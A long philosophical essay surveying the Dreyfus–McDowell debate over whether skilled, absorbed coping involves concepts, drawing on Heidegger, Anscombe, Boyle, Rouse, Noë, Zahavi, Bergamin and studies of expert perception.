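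On Dreyfus's description, a fully absorbed person has merged with a field of attractions and repulsions. Merleau-Ponty wrote of a football player for whom the pitch is no longer an object, because he has become one with it. If there are no separate objects in such a field, reasons have nothing to be about. Schear thinks it follows that no one can grasp the field in thought, even afterwards, because it has no parts that a person could hold in mind and identify again.

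According to the four premises, the coper does not notice objects, facts or herself. Schear adds a missing step, which is that concepts have nothing to apply to where there are no objects to think about. He concludes that if the description of merging is accurate, it refutes the strong thesis that rationality is the essence of human beings, but not the weaker thesis that rationality is one of their essential capacities.

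Dreyfus may not accept all of this defence. Masís points out that in the 2013 chapter Dreyfus called background coping largely "unthought" but "not unthinkable", which is hard to reconcile with Schear's reading. The stage model also poses a problem for that reading. If an expert sorts situations into types, each with its own response, then something in the field recurs and she skilfully tracks it. Perhaps she cannot identify it again in thought, but an observer might, and she might learn to do so with the observer's help.

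### The background to conceptual thought

Dreyfus thinks that absorbed coping lacks concepts and that conceptual thought depends on it. In the 2013 chapter he describes a background of meaning in which people are always already absorbed, and which they had before language or concepts. He places this background in a third space, made up of neither causes nor reasons.

Gehrman and Schwenkler illustrate Dreyfus's view with an experienced lecturer who, as she makes her argument, also sets a pace, stresses some words, makes eye contact and responds to the mood of the class. She may be thinking hard about the argument, and Dreyfus allows that an "I" can be present in such foreground activity. Her pacing, emphasis, eye contact and responses to the class belong to the background, along with things that hardly count as her actions, such as keeping her balance.

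Dreyfus argues that thinking depends on such a background. Cappuccio and Wheeler, in *Ground Level Intelligence*, connect this argument with the problem of relevance. On the orthodox view in cognitive science, which they call cognitivism, intelligent behaviour relies on inner models of the world, goals fixed in advance and stored rules. A lecturer who worked only this way would have to pick out, from everything she knows, the few facts that matter to this audience at this moment. A further rule for picking them out would not help, because she would also need to know when that rule was relevant. On Dreyfus's view she rarely faces this problem, because her skills let the situation draw her towards some things and leave others in the background before she starts to reason.

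Dreyfus first described this dependence with the image of a building, complaining that philosophers study the conceptual upper floors of knowledge and ignore the embodied coping on the ground floor. McDowell rejected the image as a relic of foundationalism, the view of knowledge that Sellars had attacked. In his last 2007 paper, Dreyfus suggested calling the relation "horizonal" instead, to avoid suggesting an indubitable ground floor from which everything else derives. Nothing appears to a person without a surrounding horizon, but she does not look at the horizon first and then infer the rest from it.

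The new image suits his position better. In *The Dreyfus-McDowell Debate and the Limits of Reason*, Hollingsworth (2018) quotes Dreyfus's earlier claim that coping opens people to a Given that is "nonconceptual but not bare". Unlike Sellars's bare sensation of red, the pull of a doorknob already has a meaning for the woman who is leaving. But Sellars would still ask what belief the pull justifies. Dreyfus's best reply is that it justifies none. The pull helps make her able to wonder whether the door is locked, but she needs ordinary evidence to settle the question.

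Two difficulties remain. The first is how a person gets from the background to a thought. Dreyfus himself asked how a nonconceptual given turns into one with conceptual content. Hollingsworth finds that he never explains how a coper without an "I" steps back and reflects. The alarm signal marks when this happens but doesn't explain how. Masís thinks Dreyfus created the problem by separating coping from concepts so sharply.

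The second difficulty is that dependence does not show that the background is free of concepts. Speech depends on breathing, yet people adjust their breathing to suit the sentence they are about to say. Conceptual thought could likewise depend on bodily coping and also shape how adults cope. Infants cope before they have any concepts, but it does not follow that adult coping contains none.

### Unnoticed or nonconceptual

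Suppose an opponent of Dreyfus is right, and the woman leaving the room sees the knob as a doorknob but pays no attention to it. She will not remember classifying it, or remember herself as turning it, and she will start to think about it only if it sticks. She will therefore report just what Dreyfus predicts. So, as reports of experience, the four premises show only that any concepts involved go unnoticed. The first premise does rule out concepts if it includes the words "even implicitly", but it then assumes what the argument was supposed to prove.

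Dreyfus offers a test in which he attends to his way of taking account of the doorknob. He says he would not find something that he saw as a doorknob. But he also holds that attending to absorbed activity changes it, so he could learn little from the test about what the activity was like before he attended to it. His opponents cannot use the test either, because if they attend to the knob and find that they see it as a doorknob, attending to it may have introduced the concept.

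Appealing to Heidegger does not settle whether absorbed coping is conceptual. Masís quotes lectures in which Heidegger said that *every* act of perceiving something has it as something, even when the person makes no statement about it, which seems to be the opposite of what Dreyfus attributes to him. Dreyfus knew of a similar passage and replied that it concerned how things connect with our understanding of being, not what coping is like. That may be right, but if Heidegger's general claims about coping don't describe experience, they can't support Dreyfus's description of what coping is like.

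The absence of an "I" counts somewhat against McDowell, because he ties the use of concepts closely to self-consciousness. It doesn't count against someone who thinks that Sartre can see the streetcar as leaving while he forgets himself. A person can also use concepts without monitoring her performance, as when she reads a road sign without checking how well she reads.

Dreyfus has one argument here that goes beyond description. He says that if an "I" were always implicitly monitoring the performance, consciously attending to the performance would not make it worse. He thinks it does, and concludes that there is no such constant monitoring. Experiments can test whether conscious attention harms performance, but even if it does, his conclusion does not follow, because implicit monitoring could be harmless even if deliberate monitoring is not. A singer might hear all along that she is in tune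 and still go flat once she starts listening for it.

In *Doing Without Representation*, Webber argues that Dreyfus's evidence counts against conceptual thought in skilled action, but not against every kind of mental representation, because some representations are nonconceptual. A representation of the knob's shape and position could guide the woman's hand without any thought about doorknobs. That would refute Dreyfus's more ambitious claim that coping needs no representations, but not his claim about concepts. Even ruling out conceptual thought, though, would not quite show that coping is nonconceptual, because perception can have conceptual content when the perceiver is not thinking anything. For example, one line in the Müller-Lyer illusion still looks longer to someone who has stopped wondering about it.

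The disagreement is about what happens when a person steps back from an activity to reflect on it. If she puts into words what was already in her experience, then that content was always of a kind that can figure in judgments, and so was conceptual. Dreyfus denies that she does this. White quotes him as saying that conceptual structures are "not implicit in our involved experience", and that reflection *transforms* that experience and so lets people encounter new structures that they can think about. Bergamin (2016) defends a similar view, that the content of practical activity must be translated before concepts can capture it.

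Masís objects that Dreyfus himself uses concepts, such as attraction and repulsion, and asks how he knows that they do not distort what he is describing. This objection is weaker than it looks, because a botanist also uses concepts to describe a plant that has none, and the description can still be true. But Dreyfus lacks evidence that the later thought has different content from the earlier experience. The dispute about shades of colour suggests testing whether people can reliably recognize the same pull when it returns and use it in a judgment. If they can, that would be some evidence that they had a concept of it. If they can only respond to it again, the idea of a translation is more plausible.

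Gehrman and Schwenkler propose a more modest standard. They read Dreyfus as trying to show that we don't have to accept the usual description of action, by offering another that is at least as plausible. He does well by that standard. The woman's experience of leaving the room doesn't force anyone to say that she applied the concept of a doorknob, though it doesn't rule this out either.

The programmer's verdict on the patch differs from the doorknob case because the patch has not withdrawn from her awareness. She is looking straight at it and sees it *as* wrong, much as the carpenter experiences a hammer as too heavy. Dreyfus counts the carpenter's experience as conceptual, so he should count her verdict as conceptual too. But he can still hold that a nonconceptual sensitivity set off her unease while she was reading smoothly, before anything seemed wrong.

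## McDowell: concepts are at work without deliberation

McDowell agrees with Dreyfus that skilled people usually act without deliberating or consulting rules, but he thinks their concepts are still at work. To defend this view, he first had to distinguish the use of concepts from the detached, general reasoning that Dreyfus thought he was praising.

### Practical wisdom and two misreadings

Aristotle thought that a good upbringing and experience enable a person to see what a situation calls for. He called this ability *phronesis*, or practical wisdom, and Dreyfus and McDowell each used it to support his own view. Van Grunsven reports that Dreyfus's examples of responding without deliberation include helping a blind person across the street and balancing work and private life after years of experience. Dreyfus compared learning such things to learning how far to stand from other people. Children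 gradually get a sense of the right distance by following their parents' example and by trial and error, without being taught a rule that allows for the size of the room and the number of people in it. According to Ward (2025), in *Transformative Embodied Cognition*, Dreyfus borrowed a phrase from Heidegger to place skilled coping outside "the domain of logos", the Greek word for reasoned speech.

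On McDowell's reading of Aristotle, the wise person need not deliberate either. Suppose a host sees that a guest is embarrassed and changes the subject. She applies no principle about guests, but the guest's embarrassment is her reason for changing the subject. She learned to notice such reasons through her upbringing, so her rationality already shapes how she sees the situation.

Dreyfus first misread McDowell as holding that concepts have to be general, and objected that a wise person responds to the concrete situation, which McDowell also believed. Dreyfus apologized in his first reply of 2007, and *Agent and Person*, a thesis chapter on the exchange, quotes his admission that "I should have known better." The chapter also points out that ten pages later he was contrasting "detached conceptual intentionality" with the involvement of the body. This was his second misreading, that McDowell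 conceives of the mind as standing back from action. McDowell protested that he meant to oppose this idea, and Dreyfus withdrew the charge in the last of the 2007 papers. He then said that his real objection was to subjectivity, the "I" that McDowell finds in every action.

### Acting for a reason without thinking of it

McDowell's own example of unreflective action is a walker on a marked trail. Where the path forks, she sees a signpost pointing right and goes right. She does not tell herself that the sign gives her a reason. Still, she goes right *because* the sign points that way, which rules out other explanations, such as that she chose at random or saw the sign without understanding it. If asked afterwards why she went right, she can say that there was a signpost. McDowell holds that a person can act for a reason without considering whether it is good enough, as long as she could have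 considered it.

A dog also responds to reasons in a sense. When it runs from danger, the danger is a good reason to run. But a person, unlike the dog, can stop and ask whether the danger is serious enough to run from. McDowell calls this ability responsiveness to reasons *as such*, and uses "conceptual" for the capacities that belong to it. *Agent and Person* notes that he presents this as a stipulation. A critic can therefore agree that the walker's turn is conceptual in McDowell's sense and still ask whether any concept helped to produce it.

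McDowell also had an older reason, taken from Ludwig Wittgenstein, for thinking that explicit thought cannot be the basic case. Wittgenstein asked how a person gets from seeing a signpost to acting on it. If understanding the sign always required interpreting it, she would have to interpret her interpretation too, and so on without end. At some point she must understand the sign without interpreting it, and act. McDowell had been defending this reading of Wittgenstein for two decades when Dreyfus took him to picture skilled people as detached followers of rules.

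### Using a concept by doing something

Philosophers usually discuss concepts as ways of classifying things, but a practical concept is a concept of a thing to do, such as catching a frisbee. A woman can use this concept in thought, when she plans an afternoon in the park, for example. McDowell makes the more surprising claim that she also uses it when she catches the frisbee. He calls this "realizing a concept of a thing to do" (quoted in Cumming, 2019, *Conceptualism and Practical Significance*). Because the catch is itself the use of the concept, she need not think about catching before or during it.

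This owes a lot to Elizabeth Anscombe, a British philosopher who held that practical reasoning ends in an action. *McDowell on action and intention #2* (2017) explains the point with her example of a man who takes pig's tripes because they are full of vitamin X and any food with vitamin X is desirable. Davidson thought these premises show only that the tripes are desirable in one respect, so the man needs a further, outright judgment in favour of taking them before he acts. McDowell disagrees. If we ask the man why he took the tripes and he mentions the vitamin, he has explained what he did, even if he was stupid to ignore the taste.

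Davidson's extra judgment seemed to help explain weakness of will. On his view, a man who takes another drink, believing that he had better not, judges against drinking when he considers everything but makes an outright judgment in favour of it. McDowell explains the case without the second judgment. The man thinks that other considerations outweigh his reason for drinking, and he acts on that reason anyway. This matters for absorbed coping because someone who snatches a frisbee out of the air does not seem to reach a verdict in favour of catching it, and McDowell's account doesn't require her to.

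McDowell says that the intention in an action takes the form "I am doing such-and-such". A person normally knows this about herself without observing it, and Anscombe called such knowledge practical. She illustrated how it differs from knowledge gained by observation with the example of a man who goes round town with a shopping list while a detective follows him, writing down what he buys. If the man buys margarine when his list says butter, the mistake is in what he did, whereas if the detective writes down the wrong thing, the mistake is in the detective's list. Practical knowledge is like the shopper's list in that it helps bring about what it is knowledge of.

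Practical knowledge can fail. Someone writing on a blackboard with her eyes shut may say that she is writing "I am a fool", but if the chalk leaves no mark, she doesn't know this, because it isn't true. Davidson's harder case is a man who presses down on a sheet of paper, hoping to make ten carbon copies of his signature. If he succeeds, he has made ten copies intentionally without knowing he was doing so. Michael Thompson replies that anyone would normally check the copies and start again if necessary, and that this is part of making them. If the man gets only one try, Thompson says, his success is more like winning a lottery. The reply preserves Anscombe's claim by broadening what counts as the action. It suggests that people know without observation what they are doing overall, but not how each part of it is going.

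The "I do" is McDowell's adaptation of Kant's idea that "I think" must be able to accompany all a person's thoughts. McDowell means only that an action belongs to the person in a way she would express by saying "I'm doing it". *Agent and Person* contrasts this with alien hand, a condition in which a person's hand does things that the person does not feel they are doing. Dreyfus took the "I do" to be a self that keeps watch over the performance. But the woman who catches a frisbee would say that she caught it, and it doesn't follow that she was thinking about herself as she jumped.

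Dreyfus says that absorbed coping belongs to the person because she can break it off. That seems too weak, since someone can stop her hiccups by holding her breath, yet hiccuping isn't something she does. McDowell adds that if Dreyfus attributes the catch to her body and distinguishes her from her body, he has two person-like things where there should be one. He concludes that Dreyfus is the one who believes in a disembodied intellect. Dreyfus replies that this describes McDowell better, since McDowell defines human beings by their ability to stand back from what they are doing. But having that ability doesn't make anyone disembodied.

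### The woman, the dog and the question "why?"

A woman and a dog each leap up and catch a frisbee. McDowell allows that both respond to the same affordance, and that the same words may describe what they do. But only the woman is realizing a practical concept, since the dog has none. The question "why?", asked as a request for her reason, therefore applies to her catch. She might say that she was keeping the frisbee off the flowerbed, or she might say "no particular reason". Anscombe pointed out that the second reply still answers the question, just as "none" answers the question of how much money someone has in her pocket. A person who says "I didn't realize I was doing that" rejects the question.

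It is fine to catch a frisbee for no particular reason, but an intuitive verdict is different. A programmer who thinks, for no particular reason, that a patch is wrong ought to doubt her verdict. She wants to say that something is wrong with the patch and she hasn't yet found out what.

Dreyfus had argued that people's basic perceptual and coping skills cannot involve reason, because other animals share them. McDowell calls this the "quick argument" and rejects it. A woman and a cat may both go through a hole in a wall, but a description that fits both may leave out something about the woman. This reply is right, but it leaves open whether reason is at work in her case.

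McDowell says that a skilled catcher realizes a concept such as *catching this*, but not by realizing further concepts of smaller things to do. Ward describes how a baseball outfielder could reach a falling ball by running so that it seems to cross his field of view at a constant rate. This always brings him to the landing spot on time, and he does not need to calculate anything or know the geometry that makes it work. McDowell can accept this, since the outfielder is still catching the ball on purpose. But an excellent fielder may differ from a decent one mostly in adjustments of this kind, which the concept of catching the ball does not describe.

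### How content can be conceptual before there is a word for it

For McDowell, perception can be conceptual without people silently describing what they see. Arthur Collins complained that this view gives experience subtitles. McDowell does hold that the ability to step back and question one's reasons comes with learning a language, but he doesn't think people have a word for everything they experience, as his reply about "that shade" of red showed. Ward calls conceptual content "potential food for thought", meaning that it can be conceptual even when nobody is thinking about it.

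Suppose a driver starts to hear an odd noise from her car. She has no name for it and at first does not attend to it. Later she notices that it comes only on left turns, and starts calling it "the rattle". On McDowell's view, the name lets her think about something that her hearing had already made available, and how the car sounded does not have to change for her to do so.

McDowell changed his mind about the form of this content. In *Mind and World* he held that an experience has the content of a whole statement, for instance *that the car is rattling*. According to Ward, he later allowed that its content might not be statement-like, provided that the person can use it in making judgments. The revised view is more plausible for absorbed coping, because it doesn't require the experience of making a fast catch to contain complete statements. But it also brings McDowell closer to people who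 call such content nonconceptual, which makes it more important to explain what calling it "conceptual" adds.

### Chuck Knoblauch's throws

Dreyfus's main evidence that reflection brings in new content was the case of Chuck Knoblauch, who played second base for the New York Yankees. Part of his job was to stop ground balls and throw them to first base before the batter got there. By Dreyfus's account, he had been voted the best infielder of the year. Then one day he began to attend to how he was throwing, to "the mechanics of it". After that he often threw wildly, and once hit a spectator in the face. He could still play brilliantly when a hard-hit ball left him no time to think, but he struggled with easy balls because he had time to think before he threw.

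Dreyfus argued that Knoblauch's reflection must have introduced a different sort of content. If Knoblauch's absorbed throwing had already been conceptual, thinking about it would only have made its existing content explicit, and Dreyfus could not see why the throws would then have gone so wrong.

McDowell's explanation uses the notion of a basic action, something a person does directly, not by means of another action. Throwing to first base is basic for a good infielder. His arm draws back before he releases the ball, but he does not throw by first drawing it back and then deciding when to release. McDowell suggests that Knoblauch tried to make those smaller movements into separate actions, so throwing to first stopped being basic for him. He still had the same concept of what to do, but he could no longer realize it directly.

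Ward makes a similar point about content. Knoblauch could see the same possibility of throwing to first whether he was playing well or badly. He let it guide him when he played well, but when he played badly he thought about which movements it called for. An actor can forget a speech he knows well by thinking about the next word, but it doesn't follow that the speech had been wordless until then.

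Dreyfus partly conceded the point in an endnote to his last 2007 paper, where he says he is convinced that misguided reflection of the kind McDowell describes could account for Knoblauch's wild throws. He still worried that ordinary monitoring, even just noticing that things are going well, is enough to interrupt the flow and make a performance worse. That may be true, but it is a different argument. Once Dreyfus accepted that McDowell's explanation was possible, he could no longer use Knoblauch to show that absorbed throwing has nonconceptual content.

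It is not clear that the Knoblauch case bears on McDowell's view. As *Agent and Person* points out, the walker on the trail gives her reason after she has turned right, while Knoblauch attended to the mechanics of his throw as he was making it. McDowell's view requires that a person be able to think about her reasons, not that she be able to throw well while thinking about her elbow.

Barbara Montero, who has written about expertise partly from her experience as a ballet dancer, doubts that thinking about his throwing caused Knoblauch's trouble, as both Dreyfus and McDowell assume. In her chapter of the 2013 collection, she notes that Knoblauch did not claim this. Dreyfus does attribute the phrase about mechanics to him, but a player might well start to study his mechanics because his throws had already gone wrong. The easy balls don't settle the question either, since they would have given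 him as much time to worry as to think. Montero's doubt is a bigger problem for Dreyfus, who needed the case as evidence, than for McDowell, who only had to show that it was compatible with his view.

### Whether conceptual capacities are always at work

Dreyfus has a better objection, which does not depend on Knoblauch. He says that people use their capacities on some occasions, but it does not follow that those capacities are somehow "operative" on all the others. For example, a woman who can speak French is not speaking it while she ties her shoes. He thinks McDowell makes a category mistake, because a capacity isn't the kind of thing that can pervade an activity. He would consider an argument from "sometimes" to "always" original and important, but he doesn't see one.

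McDowell bases his claim that conceptual capacities are always at work on his argument against the Given, not on the fact that people have these capacities. According to that argument, the walker's view of the signpost could give her a reason to turn right only if it already drew on her concepts. *Agent and Person* explains that he distinguishes between exercising a capacity, as people do when they judge, and having it operate passively, as it does when they simply see something. This distinction is coherent. When someone who can read English looks at a headline, her knowledge of English is at work whether or not she wants it to be, so she cannot see only shapes.

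The headline example shows that a conceptual capacity can operate without anyone deciding to use it, but not that this happens in absorbed coping. On Ward's weaker reading, an experience has conceptual structure if the person could reflect on it, whether or not she ever does. This answers Dreyfus's objection, since an experience can be open to reflection the whole time, just as food is edible even when no one is eating it. But this reading no longer requires concepts to do anything, so it doesn't explain what guides the woman's hand, which is what Dreyfus wanted to know.

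McDowell gives a more direct argument in his chapter of the 2013 collection. He says that when Knoblauch was playing well, he was not attending to his throw but still knew that he was throwing to first base to get a runner out. A chess master absorbed in a game also knows what he is doing and can explain a move. (Such explanations may not be accurate.) Nobody could know that he was getting a runner out without the concept of being out. If Knoblauch knew this during the throw, the concept seems to have been involved then too.

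Dreyfus could reply that people also know their addresses while asleep, so Knoblauch may have had the knowledge without its affecting his play. We can test this by asking whether his absorbed play would have changed if what he knew had changed. Suppose an umpire had announced that, for the rest of the game, only throws to second base would count. A good player would presumably start throwing there at once, perhaps with a few lapses, whereas a dog would need retraining. Dreyfus might say that the announcement changed only the overall plan, which he agrees involves an "I", and that the throw itself remained free of concepts. But the plan would then have to redirect the throw itself, and he does not explain how.

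### Whether reason is added to animal skills or transforms them

Matthew Boyle argues that this kind of difficulty is general. In *Additive Theories of Rationality* (2012), he criticizes theories that first explain perception and desire without mentioning reason, and then add reason as an independent capacity that monitors and regulates them. Ward classifies Dreyfus as an additive theorist, while acknowledging that Dreyfus never described himself that way.

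Boyle thinks that these theories face two problems, both similar to old problems for Descartes's separation of mind and body. The first is the Interaction Problem. A rider can influence a horse only from outside, by pulling on the reins. If a woman's reason were related to her catching a frisbee in the same way, it could start or stop the catch, but her reasons would not be reasons *for which she caught the frisbee*. The second is the Unity Problem. When a horse and rider clear a fence, the rider has to admit that the horse did the jumping. Similarly, if the woman's reason merely supervises an animal that sees and wants things, it is hard to say what entitles her to call that animal "I" and not "it".

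Boyle proposes instead that reason transforms the capacities people share with other animals. Longworth (2023), in *Review of Reason in Nature*, describes this as the idea that rationality shapes the fundamental kind of animal that people are. Ward compares the additive view to a plain cupcake with chocolate frosting on top, and the transformative view to a cupcake with the chocolate baked in. A dog and a woman both see a frisbee and jump for it, but the woman can also judge that things are as she sees them, or decide to ignore what she sees. On this view, her adult coping was never separate from reason, so there is no need to explain how reason comes to influence it from outside.

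This is the best answer to Dreyfus's question about "sometimes" and "always". If Boyle is right, reason affects what a person's seeing and acting are even when she isn't reflecting, unlike a capacity she uses only now and then, such as speaking French.

One objection is that the transformative view makes other animals too different from us. *Transformative Theories of Rationality: A Critique* argues that if they do not perceive in exactly the sense that people do, they do not perceive at all. That seems too strict. Ward replies in effect that the two cupcakes are both still cupcakes, and McDowell says that people and other animals share a responsiveness to affordances, which is a lot to have in common. The talk's more serious objection is that these theories conflate knowing about the world through perception with reflecting on perception. A dog may know where the frisbee is without being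 able to ask whether it should trust its eyes. Perhaps the woman knows where the frisbee is in the same way the dog does, and is also able to ask whether she should trust her eyes.

A further difficulty is that reason could transform a skill without making its content conceptual. A speaker who fits her breathing to her sentence can say "I took a breath" without feeling that she is describing an animal she supervises, but few people would conclude that concepts guide her chest muscles. The fine adjustments in a catch may be similar. They serve what the woman is doing, and her reasons can redirect them, but she need not be able to think any part of them.

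McDowell and Boyle therefore show that skilled action can draw on concepts without deliberation, and they make it likely that concepts are at work in the agent's understanding of what she is doing and why. They do not show that concepts extend to everything that makes her good at it. As Ward concedes, their view also leaves unexplained how growing up among people who give reasons changes a child's bodily skills. He looks for the answer in research on culture and child development, and suggests that children come to share and negotiate the meanings of things they had previously only responded to.

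## Positions between the two

McDowell thinks reasons can bear on an absorbed performance because the performance already draws on concepts. Dreyfus denies that it does, which makes it hard to see how a critic's reasons could apply to it. Several other philosophers accept part of each view. They differ mainly over how closely having conceptual content is connected to being open to rational assessment. Joseph Rouse treats the two as nearly the same, while Taylor Carman describes a kind of guidance that people can hardly put into concepts.

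### Conceptual because open to assessment

Rouse (2015), in *Articulating the World*, argues that Dreyfus and McDowell mean different things by "conceptual". On what Rouse calls Dreyfus's "operative process" account, a performance is conceptual only if a concept is actually present in it, for instance as a thought that helps to bring it about. Rouse reads McDowell as giving a "normative status" account, on which a performance is conceptual if it is subject to rational standards and the performer can respond to criticism based on them, whatever is going on inside her at the time. Similarly, a driver who runs a red light has broken the law whether or not he was thinking of it.

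Both men could then be right. A grandmaster playing blitz chess at two seconds a move may have no concepts in mind, but her moves still answer to the rules of chess and the aim of winning. McDowell can accept that she may be unable to express many of the patterns she recognizes except by recognizing them. Dreyfus had challenged McDowell to show how people experience these ever-present norms. Rouse replies that Dreyfus has already described this experience, since "mindless" coping is often what answering to norms is like for a skilled person.

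His main argument, which he takes from the American philosopher John Haugeland, is about mistakes. Suppose that a species of bird avoids yellow butterflies but eats one oddly mottled yellow kind. Nothing in the birds' behaviour shows that they are trying to sort butterflies by colour and failing, so we have no grounds for saying that they are wrong about the colour of the mottled ones. The same would be true of a grandmaster who only responded to the pull of a position. A move that lost her queen might be abnormal for a grandmaster, but it would not be an error, and it would not be abnormal either if the position regularly tripped up grandmasters.

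Players often blunder without feeling any tension, and the move is still a blunder. The standard it fails must therefore come from the game, not from the tension Dreyfus could say a player feels when her position gets worse. This is a good argument that absorbed play is answerable to concepts, but it does not show that concepts helped to produce any particular move. McDowell also seems to believe that concepts help to produce moves, so Rouse's settlement gives him less than he wanted.

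The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews thinks it also concedes too little to Dreyfus. Dreyfus already allowed that experts can be assessed coarsely, but he argued that their finer sensitivities escape such assessment. A critic could therefore tell the grandmaster that she attacked too soon, but not what in the position drew her to attack.

This objection is stronger as a point about explanation than about criticism. Another player can show that moving this knight on this turn loses the queen without knowing what drew the grandmaster to the knight, and that is about as fine-grained as criticism gets. The sensitivity behind the move may escape criticism. If the grandmaster is too easily drawn into attacks, refuting one move will not reveal that tendency. On Rouse's view, the programmer's verdict is answerable to the facts about the patch as soon as she reaches it.

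Nagase's defence of McDowell in *The Intimate Harmony Between the Intellect and Sensibility* (2026) suggests how a person might be answerable for the sensitivity as well. Nagase proposes asking whether *capacities* are conceptual before asking about contents. A capacity is conceptual if the person who has it can improve it by using the ways in which relevant features of a situation bear on one another. A chess player, for example, can learn to see that a square would be good for her knight if the queen were not attacking it, and use such connections to get better at reading positions. She has critical distance in how she acquires and maintains the skill, and need not stand back from each move or be able to state a rule.

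On this view, if the programmer's eye for faults keeps misleading her, she can work out which features she has been overlooking and retrain it. But even a well-trained eye is sometimes wrong, so showing that her capacity is rational does not show that this verdict is right. The test also has odd results. Nagase accepts that capacities can be more or less rational and that some animals have rational ones. And a learner who followed Stuart Dreyfus's advice to let her mistakes sink in without analysing them would presumably develop a less rational skill, even if she played just as well.

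Alva Noë, another contributor to the 2013 collection, thinks that Dreyfus and the intellectualists he attacks both assume that concepts can enter an activity only through explicit judgment. The intellectualists conclude that judgments must lie behind every skilled act, whereas Dreyfus finds no judgments behind skilled acts and concludes that they involve no concepts. Noë rejects the assumption because people can exercise their understanding in seeing and doing things. A baseball player can play under the rules without thinking about them. The rules are present in the rule book, the umpire's decisions and the players' arguments, and he can turn to them when he needs to. McDowell also rejects the assumption, so the charge of over-intellectualizing concepts applies less to him.

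Noë also has a looser standard for giving a reason. Dreyfus expects that a chess master asked to justify a move may only be able to point at the board and say that the position demands it. Noë thinks this is just the kind of answer we should want. He borrows an example from Wittgenstein, the order "Stand over there!", which can be exact even though nobody could specify the spot to the millimetre. A reason can depend on the situation in the same way.

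Pointing does seem to give a reason, but only to someone who can see what the expert is pointing at. Another master can look at the board and agree, or notice a bishop that spoils the idea, whereas a beginner learns nothing. Similarly, if the programmer points to the line that resends the payment request, she gives her colleague something to criticize if he knows enough about payments.

Noë also argues from the Müller-Lyer illusion. Because the look of the lines conflicts with the viewer's judgment, he infers that the two must have the same kind of content, so that if one is conceptual, the other is too. That doesn't follow, since a map and a sentence can conflict about where a river runs while representing it in very different ways. The illusion does show that an experience can be right or wrong about the same thing as a judgment, and that may be enough to make the experience open to criticism.

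### What expert recognition draws on

Whether concepts help to produce an expert's perception is partly a question for psychology. *Against a “Mindless” Account of Perceptual Expertise* (2018) reviews the evidence and argues against Dreyfus's comparison of expert perception to a simulated neural network in which signals travel only from the senses towards a response. Dreyfus thought that an expert's perceptual repertoire, like such a network, "requires no conceptual repertoire at all".

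The critique accepts much of his view. Radiologists' accounts of how they search an X-ray often differ from what their eyes do. In the most common kind of missed diagnosis, they look at the abnormality for a relatively long time but decide nothing is there.

But what radiologists know also affects what they see. Gymnasts, hurdlers and long jumpers often get small pelvic fractures that do not stand out on an X-ray, and a radiologist who knows that the patient is a gymnast is better at spotting one. Birdwatchers also use their knowledge flexibly. Johnson and Mervis found that they were as efficient at seeing that something is a Carolina wren as at seeing that it is a bird. If practice had simply tuned them to finer categories, they should have found it easier to identify the species.

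Assaf Harel and colleagues ran the most direct test, in experiments on car experts. They showed experts and novices a rapid series of pictures of faces, cars and airplanes, and asked them to respond whenever the same thing appeared twice in a row. Two pictures of the same car model counted as a repeat even if the colour, angle or year differed. The experts did better than the novices with cars but not with airplanes. Brain scans showed that recognizing cars produced widespread extra activity in the experts, including in regions associated with voluntary attention.

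In a second experiment, the researchers told people to attend only to the cars in half the trials and only to the airplanes in the other half. When the experts attended to airplanes, their brains responded to cars almost exactly as the novices' did. If seeing a car automatically triggered an expert's skill, the extra activity should have appeared in both halves.

This is good evidence that attention and intention help activate expert vision, though other studies have found that experts cannot help seeing familiar objects as wholes. It is weaker evidence that this vision is conceptual, because Dreyfus could say that following the instruction "attend to cars" requires a concept but the sensitivity it activates does not contain one.

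The X-ray case is harder for him. He might treat the radiologist's knowledge as part of the background that years of practice have built into her perception. That could cover her familiarity with sports injuries, but not her knowledge that *this* patient is a gymnast, which she may have read on a form a minute earlier. If she then learns that the form belonged to someone else, she has a reason to look again. The programmer's unease may similarly depend on a belief that the card company charges for every request. If so, evidence against that belief counts against her verdict, even if she never noticed that she was relying on it.

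### Describing or translating what was not conceptual

Dan Zahavi thinks that even if absorbed experience sometimes contains no concepts, people can still describe it correctly or incorrectly afterwards. In *Mindedness, mindlessness and first person authority*, he objects that Dreyfus allows only two possibilities, that a person is unconscious of what she is doing or that she is monitoring it. Someone listening to a song usually isn't thinking about her listening, but she isn't unconscious of it either. Zahavi prefers to say that she hears *consciously*, because "awareness *of* her hearing" suggests an inner spectator. This pre-reflective self-awareness requires no concepts or language, so infants and many animals have it too.

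Zahavi uses pre-reflective awareness to explain why people can speak with authority about their own minds. A patient who learns from her psychoanalyst that she is angry with her brother has no special authority on the matter. If she consciously feels angry and says so, anyone who doubts her will usually suspect her of being insincere, not mistaken. Pre-reflective awareness does not amount to authoritative self-knowledge, but Zahavi thinks nobody could have such knowledge without it. Putting the experience into words takes reflection, which changes the experience by separating and accentuating features that were only implicit in it. This change involves both gain and loss, but the description still has to be faithful to what the person lived through.

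Dreyfus thinks reflection transforms the experience much more radically. Zahavi asks how he could know this, since he would have to compare the description with the original experience, which he can examine only by reflecting on it. This is a fair challenge to the claim that reflection always falsifies experience, but it doesn't show that any particular report is accurate. Having authority about an experience also doesn't give someone authority about its causes. The radiologists who misdescribed their eye movements may have been right about what searching was like. Similarly, the programmer can say with authority that she began to feel uneasy at the line that resends the request, but not that this line caused the unease.

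Bergamin (*In the Beginning was the Word*, 2016) agrees with Dreyfus that the content of coping has to change before it can serve as a reason. He calls this translation "Naming", though it need not involve a word and can be as simple as picking something out as "this". One of his best arguments starts from a case that McDowell discusses. People keep a certain distance from whoever they are talking to, and the right distance depends on their culture. Someone at a party who is asked why she is standing two feet away will probably say she hadn't realized she was. McDowell concludes that standing there is not an exercise of her agency and so falls outside his claim about concepts. He compares it to favouring one's right hand.

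Bergamin finds this unconvincing. If a friend presses the woman about why she stepped back, she may say that she was giving the other person room, or just that it didn't feel right to stand so close. Bergamin noticed something similar when he was learning to pronounce the Spanish *j*. At first he was self-conscious about the sound, and later he realized only in retrospect that he had been making it naturally. Unlike a knee jerk, such habits can be learned and adjusted. They therefore look like things a person does, guided by content that is not conceptual until she reflects on it. McDowell could reply that such habits are a long way from expert judgment. But if his thesis doesn't cover them, he has to explain why it does cover the small adjustments in an expert's performance.

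Bergamin distinguishes human coping from animal coping by calling it "post-conceptual", because people use concepts to build a world and then find their way around it as directly as animals do in their surroundings. A cricketer, for example, first has to learn what a wicket is and what it means to be out. Bergamin agrees with Rouse that Dreyfus and McDowell are largely compatible, but adds that Dreyfus is interested in the moment of throwing or catching, while the concepts of cricket belong to the game around it. The programmer fits this description well, because she may respond to a payment request, which no animal could do, as directly as a squirrel responds to a branch.

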